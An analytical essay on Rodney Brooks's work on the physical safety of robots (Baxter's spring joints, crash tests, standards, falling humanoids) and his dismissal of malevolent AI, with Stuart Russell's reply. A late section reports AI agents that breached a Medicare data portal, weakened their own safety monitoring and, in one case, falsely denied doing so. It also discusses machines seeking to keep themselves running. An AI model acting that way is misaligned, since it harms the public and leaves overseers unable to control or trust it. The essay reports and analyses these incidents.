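# Rodney Brooks on the physical safety of robots near people

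## How Baxter was made safe to work beside (2008–2018)

Roboticist Rodney Brooks took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981, joined the MIT faculty in 1984 and directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory from 1997 to 2007, according to his MIT CSAIL biography, *Rodney Brooks*. In 1990 he co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2008 he started Rethink Robotics, which built factory robots until it closed in 2018, and he later co-founded another robot company, Robust AI.

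Brooks takes seriously the risk that a robot's weight, speed, force or fall will injure someone, and he thinks engineers have to solve this problem before robots can share space with people. His company, Rethink, tried to solve it for factories with Baxter, a two-armed robot launched in 2012. He is not worried about malevolent AI, meaning a machine that intends to harm people and understands them well enough to do it, and he argued in a 2014 essay that this fear is misplaced.

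### Why factories fenced their robots

On 25 January 1979 Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system had a fault. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, also recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan. Unhooking the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada hopped over it and accidentally set the arm moving.

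Such arms were dangerous for mechanical reasons. In a conventional industrial robot, a motor drives the joint through a gearbox, with rigid connections throughout. The controller compares the arm's position with its planned position and quickly corrects any difference. This suits a welding line, but an arm that meets a person's chest will push harder to get back on course.

Gears make a collision worse. A gearbox with a ratio of N to 1 multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the limb, by N squared, so a 100:1 gearbox makes a small rotor ten thousand times as hard to move. The limb therefore hits a person with the motor's multiplied inertia as well as its own. The rigid connection between motor and limb also leaves the robot unable to sense force, as MIT News' *Professor emeritus Rodney Brooks refines the sequel to iRobot* explains. Factories therefore put robots in workcells, fenced or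 sensor-guarded areas that keep people away while the machine runs.

### A spring in every joint

Rethink sold Baxter as a collaborative robot, an industrial robot designed to work near people without a fence. The company promised "No safety cages" in its launch brochure (Rethink Robotics, 2012).

The promise depended largely on the series elastic actuator, a motor and gearbox connected to the limb by a spring. Gill Pratt and Matthew Williamson invented it at MIT and described it at a robotics conference in 1995. Williamson, a former doctoral student of Brooks, later directed technology development at Rethink. In *Safe, Cheap, and Smart*, Williamson (2015) attributes Baxter's safety to these springs and to the small loads its arms could carry.

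The motor turns the gearbox, the gearbox turns one end of the spring, and the other end of the spring moves the joint. When the limb meets resistance, its end of the spring lags behind and the spring twists. A sensor measures the twist. Since a spring's torque grows in proportion to its twist (Hooke's law), the controller can work out the torque on the joint:

torque = stiffness × (angle at the gearbox end − angle at the limb end)

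Some invented numbers show the scale. Suppose that a shoulder spring has a stiffness of 800 newton-metres per radian. The gearbox end has turned to 31 degrees, but the limb end is stuck at 30 because the hand, 0.7 metres from the shoulder, has met somebody's arm. One degree is 0.0175 radians, so the spring carries 14 newton-metres and the hand presses with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. In a joint fifty times stiffer, the same one-degree error would produce 1,000 newtons, if the motor could supply that much. (The example ignores the weight of the robot's own arm, which a real controller has to subtract.)

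To make the joint press less hard, the controller turns the motor back until the spring is less twisted. This controls force by controlling an angle, which motors and gears do much better than controlling force directly. The spring also makes the joint compliant, meaning that it yields when pushed, even before any software reacts.

The springs in Baxter's joints make its movements less precise. *Introduction to Baxter and Sawyer*, a set of course notes from Northwestern University, compares this to holding a steel rod through a spring instead of directly in the hand. The tip of a rod held directly goes exactly where the hand goes, but with a spring in between, it bounces around unless the hand moves very slowly.

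### Weak motors, and a sonar ring with no safety function

The springs were one of several protections. Rethink explained in *Sawyer Advanced Specifications*, a 2016 document about Baxter and its one-armed successor Sawyer, that it had chosen motors and gearboxes with a very low maximum torque, which a software fault could not exceed. Baxter's payload was correspondingly small. Williamson gives it as 2 kilograms, and the University of Maryland's *Baxter Research Robot* page lists 2.2, including the gripper.

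The robots also had to move slowly. In *Safety Concerns for Collaborative Robots*, Tobe (2014) reported from an industry workshop where Brooks spoke that robots of this type were much slower than caged machines, and that the safety standards at the time would not have allowed bigger or faster ones.

The gearboxes also turned easily when someone pushed on an arm, so they could shove it away against the force of its motors. Anthony Robson, Rethink's hardware product manager, went further in MD+DI's *Robots That Play Well with Others*, saying there was "no danger of being clamped or squeezed by Baxter."

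Baxter's arms protected workers by being weak, giving way when pushed, and stopping when they hit something. Its ability to detect people is more doubtful as a safety feature. Rethink wrote in its 2016 document that the sonar ring had no safety function. In the factory version, the ring drove a visual indicator and did not change how the arms moved. The brochure advertised all-round sonar and a front camera, and MIT News counted the head sensors, which could recognise that someone was nearby, among the robot's safety features. Brooks told MIT News that Baxter was "aware of people and safe to be around people".

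Xconomy's *Rod Brooks and Rethink Reveal an Industrial Robot for the Masses* reported that at the launch in September 2012, Brooks put his head in the path of a moving arm and the arm stopped abruptly. The demonstration showed his confidence in the robot, but as evidence of safety it covers only one arm at one speed, with a man who knew the arm was coming.

### Cutting the power without dropping the arm

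Industrial robots have an emergency stop, usually a red button, that cuts power to the motors. On a collaborative robot, cutting the power can itself be dangerous. Its gearboxes are easy for a person to push, so gravity can easily pull the arm down, and somebody may have a hand or head under it.

Rethink's remedy was a circuit that needed no active power and used the back current from the unpowered motor as a very strong brake. Brooks (2026) described it in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* while discussing walking humanoids, for which he thinks nobody has yet invented an equivalent.

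When a falling arm turns its motor, the motor acts as a generator. If a circuit joins the motor's terminals, the voltage drives a current through the windings, and the current produces a torque that opposes the turning. The faster the arm falls, the harder the motor resists, and the gearbox multiplies this drag by the square of its ratio. At zero speed there is no current and no braking, so an arm with only this brake would sink slowly instead of locking in place, which is arguably better for a person trapped underneath.

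Brooks calls the circuit unique, but the principle behind it was not unique to Baxter. Kollmorgen's *Emergency Brake of Permanent Magnet Servo Motors* (2015) describes a motor's own voltage as a common means of stopping a machine after a power failure, and Epson's *Protective Functions* describes a robot whose emergency stop triggers a relay that short-circuits the motor's power wires. Whatever was new must have been in Rethink's particular design, about which Brooks gives no details.

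### Crash tests and the limits of a spring

Mitch Rosenberg, Rethink's vice president of marketing, called robots like Baxter "inherently safe" in EHS Today's *Setting the Safety Standard for Cage-Free Robots* (2012). Aaron Edsinger, whose company Meka Robotics used the same kind of actuator, said in Machine Design's *The rise of soft robots and the actuators that drive them* (2013) that such a robot "just bumps off without causing harm". Experiments in Germany had already cast doubt on how much the actuators' springs contributed to safety.

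For *Requirements for Safe Robots* (2009), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger drove a 14-kilogram robot arm into a car crash-test dummy at up to 2 metres per second. The arm came from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, and had moderately flexible joints. When it struck the dummy's head, the force peaked and fell within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the torque in the joint rose. The joint therefore gave too late to soften the blow, and on the robot's side the inertia of the limb determined the force.

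The researchers then simulated the same blow with softer joints. The Head Injury Criterion, a score that car-safety engineers calculate from the acceleration of the head, was 28.8 at all three stiffnesses. Collision detection made no difference either, even with an ideally fast signal, because the motors could not remove the arm's energy in time. Soft padding did help. Rethink's parts list for Sawyer includes pads for several sections of the arm, at $50 or $60 a kit, but has no figures for how much they soften a blow.

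So in a hard blow to the head, Baxter's springs probably gave little more protection than any light arm with slightly flexible joints would have. They offered a greater advantage over a stiff, heavy industrial robot, whose motor inertia adds to the impact. Haddadin and colleagues also accept that a softer joint might reduce the force on softer parts of the body, where contact lasts longer.

How much does a light arm help, then? For a free impact, one in which nothing holds the head in place, Haddadin and colleagues treat the robot and the head as two masses with a spring between them. The peak force is:

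F = v × √(K × M_R × M_H / (M_R + M_H))

Here v is the speed of the impact, K the stiffness of the contact, M_R the effective mass of the robot and M_H the mass of the head. As the robot gets heavier, the force levels off because the head gets knocked aside. Their curve reaches 90 per cent of the ceiling at an effective robot mass of about 17 kilograms, which implies a head of about 4 kilograms. The DLR arm's effective mass is also about 4 kilograms, so by the same formula it already delivers 70 per cent of the force of an infinitely heavy robot. Making a robot lighter therefore reduces the force less than one might expect, whereas reducing its speed lowers the force in direct proportion.

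No free impact at 2 metres per second or less came near the car industry's thresholds for serious head injury, even in tests with an industrial robot of 2,350 kilograms. The DLR arm hit a volunteer in the chest at 2.7 metres per second and in the head at 1.5 without causing injury. But Haddadin and colleagues estimated, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that even a light robot moving at 2 metres per second could break an upper jaw. Rethink listed the same speed as the maximum for Sawyer's tool, with 1 metre per second as typical. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested neither of Rethink's robots.

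They also object to springs themselves. A spring can store energy and release it like a catapult, moving a limb faster than its motor could. In the worst case, they argue, this makes a compliant joint more dangerous than a stiff one. This looks like a small worry for a robot as weak as Baxter, since the spring in the invented example above would hold about an eighth of a joule. But stored energy grows with the square of the twist, so the objection quickly becomes more serious as machines get stronger.

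Clamping is a different hazard, in which the robot presses a person against a table or a wall. Haddadin and colleagues cite a United Auto Workers report in which most robot injuries involved clamping. Low torque and joints that yield to a push are the right defence against it, so Baxter's design was strong on this point. Robson's "no danger" is still an overstatement, because when a robot arm is almost straight, a modest torque at the elbow can produce a very large force along the arm, much as a person can push hardest with nearly straight legs. The researchers found that even a light robot could become seriously dangerous in such positions. The same geometry applied to Baxter's arms, though its small motors would have reduced the force.

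### What the safety standards covered

Because even a gentle arm can hold a sharp part, Rethink told customers to carry out a risk assessment of the whole installation, including grippers, fixtures, workpieces and nearby machines. They had to score each hazard by how likely and how frequent exposure was, how bad the injury would be and whether a person could avoid it, then reduce the risks and score them again. Some customers added sensors that slowed or stopped the robot when someone approached. Rethink wrote that, as of early 2016, no customer had needed a cage for a Baxter.

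When Baxter appeared, its users had little by which to judge its safety. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, allowed people and robots to work together if the robot stayed within one of three limits: 0.25 metres per second, 80 watts or 150 newtons. Haddadin and colleagues thought these limits needlessly strict. Jeff Fryman, director of standards development at the Robotic Industries Association, told EHS Today in 2012 that makers of the new cage-free robots did not claim to comply with that edition, probably because the technical data behind it were incomplete. "The only person who is on the line is the user that bought it," he said.

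A revised ISO 10218 had come out in 2011, with one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. It recognised four ways for people and robots to share space. A robot could stop when someone entered its area, move only while a person guided it by hand, slow down as people came closer, or have too little power and force to do serious harm. Rethink placed both its robots in the last category, as limited in power and force "via inherent design".

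That category needs a figure for how much force is acceptable. The supplementary specification that provided such figures, ISO/TS 15066, came out only in 2016. It drew on a study at the University of Mainz in which a probe one centimetre square was pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 volunteers until each said it had begun to hurt. At the pressures in the resulting table, three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain and none had been bruised. The specification doubles the permitted values for brief knocks. Before the specification came out, Rethink admitted, customers had been judging the likely severity of injuries "using common sense".

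Sawyer had firmer safety credentials than Baxter. Rethink listed it under the 2011 standard for robots, ISO 10218-1. The successor company, also called Rethink Robotics, states that the German testing firm TÜV Rheinland certified Sawyer to that standard and to PLd Category 3, a reliability grade under which no single fault should disable a safety function. Rethink claimed that Baxter belonged to the power-and-force category but cited no such certificate for it in its 2016 document. Sawyer's certificate covered only the robot. Writing about a later edition, The Robot Report noted that operators still had to assess the gripper and the rest of the application.

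### Sales, closure and the cost of the springs

Brooks writes that Rethink delivered thousands of Baxters and Sawyers to factories between 2012 and 2018. One Sawyer in Oregon ran until late 2025 and logged 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break. Crowe (2018), in *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown*, could not establish a total, but reported that sales had passed 1,000 by September 2015 and that a good portion had gone to universities. Brooks may well be right about the number, but he leaves out the laboratories, where Baxter was arguably more successful than in factories.

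Rethink closed on 3 October 2018, after raising $149.5 million. Sales had fallen short, cash was low and a plan to sell the company had collapsed at the last minute. Paul Maeder, an investor and board member, says in ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics* that the preferred buyer, a Chinese company, backed out because it feared the US government would block the deal.

The springs in Baxter's actuators made it safer, but they contributed to its poor sales by making it less precise. Crowe interviewed a dozen former distributors and integrators, and all of them named the actuators as a major reason for the robots' lack of precision. Ilian Bonev, a robotics professor who co-founded a rival arm maker, called the flexible joints "good for safety, but bad for precision and motion performance." Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters to load and unload its machines and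 found that they missed their target positions.

Brooks had seen the risk by 2012, when he conceded in a talk to engineers that Baxter was a poor choice for precise work and said he did not know whether customers would judge a robot by its ease of training rather than precision. At the 2014 workshop, he was counting on software to improve speed and precision without changing the hardware. Maeder concludes that the software needed to compensate for the springs became expensive, and that removing the springs would have required designing a new robot.

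Customers were still buying safe robots, however, from Universal Robots, a Danish competitor. Its arms had stiff joints, detected a collision from motor current and joint position, and then stopped. One of its managers told Machine Design in 2013 that about 80 per cent of its installations needed no enclosure. Steve Leach, whose firm distributed both makes, sold no Rethink robots in his first twelve months and one Universal robot in his first week. Universal sold its 25,000th arm in September 2018, a month before Rethink closed.

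Rethink chose the springs for cost as well as safety, because they let it use cheap motors and gearboxes. Sawyer sold for about $26,000 when Universal's arms started at closer to $50,000. Former partners and customers also complained that few factories wanted a second arm and that the closed design made it hard to fit other companies' grippers. Neither Crowe nor ASME mentions an injury among the reasons for Rethink's closure.

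## Brooks's case against fearing malevolent AI (2014–2024)

In November 2014, while Rethink was selling Baxter, Brooks published *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* on the company's website, and the website Robohub republished it. He told people to "relax" and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had both voiced alarm, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that become far more capable than people.

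### What a malevolent machine would need

Brooks argued that a machine could be evil towards people only if it intended to do something and understood human goals, motives and behaviour. To succeed, it would also need a direct understanding of the world and "dexterous hands and/or other tools that could out manipulate people".

He thought that machine learning had supplied none of this. A trained network could tell whether a picture showed a cat, but it did not know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It had no goals of its own, and it could not explain how it had reached an answer or work out what would follow if the answer were false.

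Brooks's main examples were his own products. The Roomba, he wrote, perhaps had more volition than any other robot. It comes out on a schedule, slows down near obstacles, and circles over a dirty patch until its acoustic sensor stops detecting grit. But it does not know that humans exist and treats a person like any other obstacle, whereas even a sheep knows that people are a special kind of thing. Baxter was slightly more aware of people, since it stopped and backed off when it hit one, but its software did not connect the person in its way with the person who had trained it.

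Brooks did not expect faster computers to close the gap. Winged aircraft had flown for over a century before MIT researchers got one to land on a branch, which took new mathematics about stalling wings as well as more computing power. The Cyc project had spent twenty years encoding common sense in millions of logical sentences without giving a machine even a simple understanding of the world. Brooks thought that, with spectacular luck, researchers might build AI with the intentionality of a lizard in another thirty years.

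Brooks's argument about the timescale is the weakest part of the essay. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and both tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, but still told his readers that it was too far off to worry about. Sotala replied that if nobody knows, it might come soon or late.

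The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, quotes Sotala's reply in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) and adds a comparison with flight. Somebody in 1850 had good reason to doubt that aeroplanes would fly within 60 years, but no good reason to be sure that they were centuries away. MIRI points out that Bostrom did not think human-level AI was imminent, and thought that surveyed experts gave too little weight to late dates. The case for starting early was that safety might take longer than capability. If powerful AI were 200 years away and safe AI 250, powerful AI would still arrive 50 years before it could be made safe.

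### Harm without malice

Brooks's examples also show a gap in his argument. Baxter could protect a person without knowing what a person was, but a machine can also hurt someone without knowing it, as the transfer vehicle that killed Robert Williams did in 1979. So although the Roomba's ignorance of people shows that it cannot be malevolent, it is safe because it is small and weak.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the problem of harm without malice that same week, in what MIRI describes as a reply to Brooks and others. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A capable machine chooses the actions that score best on the goal its designers gave it, and the designers may have left something out. Russell argued that if the machine can vary n things and its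 goal depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, including some that people care about.

An invented hospital robot shows how this happens. It earns one point per delivery, and each delivery takes five minutes of driving. Every minute it spends giving way to people is a minute when it cannot drive. If it gives way for w minutes in an hour, then:

score = (60 − w) / 5

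The score is highest, at 12, when w is zero, so a robot that maximises it will never give way to anyone. It behaves this way because its designers forgot to include nurses in the score, not because it is malevolent.

Russell added that any sufficiently capable machine will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete whatever task it has. Arguments about extinction depend heavily on this claim, because without it, people would switch off a robot whose badly specified goal made it misbehave.

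Three years later, Brooks (2017) took up this kind of argument in an essay on common mistakes in predicting AI. He accepted that mild versions of the problem exist. After he bought an airline ticket, websites kept showing him ads for tickets to the same city, which he blamed on badly designed evaluation functions in the advertising software. But he rejected the well-known story of a machine that is told to make paper clips and turns all the matter it can reach into them. He argued that no such machine could exist, because one clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing for people. He called the opposite view "just plain dumb", using an unnamed opponent's own phrase against them.

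This does not answer Russell, because a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. A burglar knows that householders want to keep their jewellery. Russell's machine could predict people's objections accurately and still treat them as obstacles, since its goal gives them no weight. Perhaps Brooks meant that engineers would notice the fault in earlier, weaker machines. That is a better argument, but it works only if the fault appears in those machines while people can still correct it.

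Brooks also dismissed the hope of proving mathematically that an AI system shares human goals. Large teams working for years cannot prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers, he wrote, so nobody will prove much about a large AI system. He added that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which are stronger than us and have desires of their own, without proving any theorems about them. He is probably right about the proofs, but being unable to prove a powerful system safe is a reason to be more careful with it. The comparison with horses also doesn't address Russell's worry that AI could become better at planning than people, since nobody expected that of horses.

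### What Brooks worried about instead

Brooks kept to this view in later years. In WBUR's *'We Hardly Understand Anything'* (2016), he said that people were worrying about super-intelligent robots when robots were not yet even close to being "poorly intelligent". He added that a chess program could beat any human but could not play tic-tac-toe and did not know it was playing a game. In a lecture at Oxford, Brooks (2018) called artificial superintelligence "rather poorly defined". He told Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, that "we don't have anything anywhere near as good as an insect", so he was not afraid of superintelligence arriving soon.

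Brooks's argument did not come from hostility to intelligent machines. In a video quoted by The Robot Report, he said that people imagine AI systems as smart machines with wants and desires. He added, "I wish they did, but that's not what we've been able to do".

In July 2017 Musk called for urgent regulation of AI as the biggest risk facing civilisation. Brooks replied, "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas," according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. He added that the people giving such warnings did not work in AI themselves. This was true of Musk and Hawking but not of Russell, a leading AI researcher.

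Brooks's remark about Teslas is the closest he comes, in these essays and interviews, to saying that physical safety is the real problem and superintelligence is not. He never says so outright, and the 2014 essay does not compare the two dangers. The contrast is an interpretation based on his dismissal of malevolent AI and his long effort to make robots safe around people.

Brooks told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2021 that his proudest achievement at Rethink was getting factory robots "out of the cage" and making them "absolutely safe" to be near. Crash research on light robot arms does not support the claim of absolute safety. He also described a self-driving car that stopped across a pedestrian crossing near his home because a woman was standing two feet away, trying to unlock her car. A man with a pushchair had to go out into the intersection to get round it. Brooks complained that such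 cars put people at risk without their consent.

In 2014, a writer for Motherboard agreed with Brooks that intelligent machines were a long way off, but objected that he and Musk both played down present-day dangers, such as armed drones and the loss of jobs to robots like Baxter. Brooks was selling Baxter at the time, so he had a commercial interest in calming people's fears, though that does not make his arguments wrong.

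In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* (July 2024), Brooks set out three laws named in honour of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The second law comes closest to addressing safety. Under it, robots that share a space with people "must not take away from people's agency, particularly when the robots are failing", and Brooks adds that they will inevitably fail at times.

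His examples are mostly about obstruction. Hospital robots that carry laundry can block nurses who are rushing a critically ill patient to treatment. Driverless cars drove up to burning buildings and stopped, sometimes on top of the fire hoses, and the firefighters could neither move them nor communicate with them. The law covers more than physical safety, because a robot can break it without touching anyone, but it sets no limit on how hard a robot may hit someone.

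The other two laws concern expectations and reliability. A robot's appearance leads people to expect certain abilities, and the robot has to meet those expectations. Robot technologies also need at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9 per cent of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine of reliability. A robot at 99.9 per cent that attempts 100 tasks a day will fail about once every ten days. Ten years later, it will still fail about once every hundred days. This is why Brooks cares so much about what happens to people nearby when a robot fails.

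He published three laws of AI the same month. The first is that people who see an AI system do one thing well wildly overestimate what else it can do. The second is that most successful systems have a person somewhere in the loop whose intelligence covers for their mistakes. The third is that rare situations take decades to find and fix unless engineers limit where they use a system. Brooks warned in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that without such limits, brittle systems would cause "economic and perhaps safety upheavals". By 2024, then, he allowed that AI software might be dangerous, but because it was brittle rather than malicious.

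### The argument in 2026

Software agents, in which a language model carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, have since tested the argument of the 2014 essay. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

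The agent did not need hands to do this. Brooks had allowed for "other tools" in 2014, but he described a vacuum cleaner and a factory robot in action and did not consider what a program might do over a network.

An AI can clearly do harm without intent or an understanding of people, even if malevolence may require both. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An agent that pursues its task past a boundary is much closer to Russell's badly specified goal than to the murderous film computers Brooks mocked.

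The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Breaking into one portal falls far short of overpowering everyone who would try to stop the machine, and a list of 19 failures doesn't give a failure rate without the number of tasks attempted. But the incidents do count against Brooks's sense of timing. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and offered this as a sign of how far AI was from improving itself. His claim about programs is no longer true. Brooks could still say that the agents have no real intentions, but this is less reassuring now that they can do damage without any.

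Brooks himself had become more cautious about language models by then. In March 2025, and again in January 2026, he predicted that developers would surround these models with mechanisms "to keep them boxed in", most of which nobody had yet invented. He wrote that companies could not release models straight from training.

Brooks's reason was that language models make things up. A model learns which word is likely to come next, so it produces something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. Lawyers had filed briefs citing cases that did not exist. When Brooks asked ChatGPT how to adapt a compiler to Apple's M1 chip, it gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist. He saw the citations in Google's Gemini as a step towards fixing this, and thought specialised coding assistants had made real progress.

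"Boxing in" is also a sensible response to the OpenAI incidents, although Brooks proposed it for a different fault. Citations help readers catch false statements, but they would not have kept an agent out of the Medicare portal. Keeping it out requires limits on what the agent can reach and do. Those limits have to be outside the agent's control, as the agents that weakened their own monitoring show.

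## Why Brooks keeps three metres from a walking humanoid (2025)

In September 2025 Brooks published *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay mostly about robot hands. In a shorter section on legs near the end, he advises people to "not come closer than 3 meters to a full size walking robot".

The advice is awkward for companies that make humanoid robots, because the main argument for a human shape is that the robot can work in places built for people. Brooks gives the example of elderly care, where a robot would have to help someone out of bed or let them lean on it. A small robot is too weak for this, and a robot strong enough to do it would have to be closer than three metres.

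### Stiff legs and strong motors

When people walk, their tendons act as springs. Each step stretches the tendons, above all the Achilles tendon, and they return the energy on the next step. Brooks points to mechanical walkers, with no motor or computer, that can walk down a gentle slope using only the energy of the descent. He writes that researchers have worked for decades on robots that walk like this without making them practical.

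Today's humanoids balance with powerful electric motors instead. Most use some version of zero-moment point (ZMP) control, a method more than fifty years old that relies on force sensors in the feet. When a robot stands on one foot, the floor pushes up on the whole sole, and the ZMP is the point where a single upward push would have the same effect. The foot stays flat while the ZMP is inside the sole, but if the ZMP reaches the edge, the foot starts to roll over and the robot tips.

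For a simplified robot with all its weight at a constant height h above the floor:

ZMP = x − (h / g) × a

Here x is the position of the centre of mass, a is its acceleration and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose the centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and 12 centimetres behind the toes when somebody shoves the robot forward. The robot brakes by pressing with its toes, which moves the ZMP forward. But the ZMP cannot pass the toes, so the foot can slow the body at no more than 1.3 metres per second squared. In this model, a shove that leaves the robot moving faster than about 0.4 metres per second will topple it unless it takes a quick step or swings its upper body.

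Brooks thinks companies have added reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, though they say little about it. The robots fall less often as a result, but he writes that these controllers need the robot's whole structure to be very stiff.

That description doesn't fit every robot. When a reader asked about Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, Brooks agreed that it stored some energy mechanically. Another reply, apparently from somebody at Agility, said that older versions had fibreglass springs and that the motors could now imitate springs. Springs would not make a fall harmless, though. The German crash tests on robot arms found that a flexible joint gives way too late to soften a hard blow.

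### Where the energy goes in a fall

A quick recovery step takes a burst of motor power. Brooks explains that if the step works, the legs get rid of the extra energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If the robot falls anyway, its legs may be swinging freely with that energy still in them, and a metal foot or shin can hit anyone in the way.

A reader suggested that the robot cut power to its motors when it senses that it is falling. Brooks replied that the limbs would already be moving fast, "like an axe falling on you", and that the whole heavy machine would still come down.

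Brooks is right about the falling weight, but he is too quick to dismiss making the limbs safer. The kind of braking that stopped Baxter's arms from dropping could also take some energy out of a swinging leg. It could not hold the robot up, though, and cutting power to a standing robot may make it fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap".

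### Does twice the size mean eight times the danger?

Brooks had walked within centimetres of half-size humanoids and felt quite safe. He warns that full-size ones are much more dangerous because mass grows with the cube of length. A robot 50 per cent larger in every dimension has 1.5³ = 3.375 times the mass, and one twice as large has 8 times.

From F = ma, he concludes that giving the bigger robot the same acceleration takes s³ times as much energy. He adds that a limb's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only as s². The bigger robot may therefore need proportionally thicker legs, in which case doubling the robot's size could take more than eight times the energy.

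There is a mistake here, and correcting it makes his point stronger. F = ma gives a force, and energy is force times distance. Distances are also s times longer in the bigger robot, so the energy grows as s⁴. The energy of a fall shows the same pattern:

energy = mass × g × height of the centre of mass

A 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres releases about 618 joules. An exact half-size copy weighs 8.75 kilograms, has its centre of mass at 0.45 metres and releases about 39 joules. The ratio is 16. (Brooks's cube does hold for a swinging leg if it moves at the same speed in both robots.)

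In January 2026 Brooks misstated his argument, writing that the danger was "roughly cubicly proportional to the weight of the robot". He should have said the cube of its height. Taken literally, this wording would make a robot of twice the height, and so eight times the weight, 512 times as dangerous.

Real small humanoids are not half-size copies of big ones. The Unitree G1, a popular Chinese model, is about 1.3 metres tall. It weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms), according to Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026). Unitree's H1 is about 1.8 metres tall but weighs only about 47 kilograms. The largest humanoids are approaching 200 pounds (91 kilograms), according to humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, which summarises a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. The table assumes that the heaviest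 robots are as tall as the H1 and that every robot's centre of mass is at half its height.

| Robot | Height | Weight | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact half-size copy | 0.9 m | 8.75 kg | 39 J |
| Unitree G1 | 1.3 m | 32 kg | 204 J |
| Unitree H1 | 1.8 m | 47 kg | 415 J |
| Heaviest humanoids | 1.8 m | 91 kg | 803 J |

So a full-size humanoid falls with two to four times the energy of a G1, rather than eight or sixteen times. The gap is smaller mainly because the G1 is fairly big and falls with five times the energy of a true half-size copy of the larger robot. Brooks's scaling argument is sound, but it may make people too relaxed about the small robots on sale now.

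The effect of size also depends on how the robot hits someone. If a falling robot is modelled as a rigid rod toppling from upright, the top of a 1.3-metre rod is moving at 3.4 metres per second by the time it has tilted 45 degrees. The top of a 1.8-metre rod is moving at 3.9, nearly twice the speed at which the German researchers thought even a light robot could break an upper jaw. In their formula for a blow to a head that is free to move, the impact levels off as the robot gets heavier, so the 91-kilogram robot would hit only about 30 per cent harder than the G1. Weight matters far more if the robot lands on someone lying on the floor, because the body cannot move away from the blow.

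Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter machines. In his January review, Brooks suggested that many were doing so because they had reached the same conclusion he had. But he pointed out that a light robot cannot carry much or support an elderly person.

### Three metres or three feet?

Brooks does not explain how he arrived at three metres, but simple geometry suggests the distance is sensible. A robot 1.8 metres tall that falls without bending reaches 1.8 metres from its feet, and an arm stretched above its head might add half a metre. That leaves about 70 centimetres for a stumbling step. A robot that staggers further before it falls could still hit someone three metres away.

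A *New York Times* profile republished by the Deccan Herald gives the distance as three feet (0.91 metres) rather than three metres. Brooks may have used that figure in the interview, but it looks like a confusion of units. A person three feet away would be well within reach of a falling full-size robot.

Brooks's direct evidence is thin. He told a reader that he had been much too close to a Digit when it fell "a few years ago", and that he had not dared to go near a walking one since. He does not say it hit him. If it was one of the older Digits, which had springs in their legs, the incident supports his concern about heavy machines falling more than his concern about stiff ones.

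Brooks also notes that in company videos, people stay away from walking humanoids unless there is a big table in between. This suggests the companies are cautious, but they might also keep people out of the shot to avoid spoiling it. Some people do get close to humanoids. At a conference in Chicago in June 2026, the robots shook hands with visitors and handed out snacks.

Brooks cites no injuries. He also has a commercial interest, since his company, Robust AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. He complains that investors ask why the company bothers when humanoids are about to take over the work.

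### How hard a falling humanoid hits

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful measurements in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*. They pushed over a 42-kilogram humanoid called PM01 and recorded the pressure on the floor with a film that changes colour. The pressure under the torso peaked at 122.8 megapascals. One megapascal is roughly the weight of ten kilograms on every square centimetre. Pads of a soft material that stiffens on impact reduced the peak to 71.6 megapascals.

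A second test is more relevant, because a floor is much harder than a person. The robot swung its arm into a punching bag, and the peak pressure was 19.4 megapascals without padding and 8.0 with it. Even the padded figure is more than three times the ISO/TS 15066 pain limit for collaborative robots, which is 2.4 megapascals for a brief knock to the breastbone. The comparison is rough, because a punching bag differs from a chest and pain is well short of serious injury.

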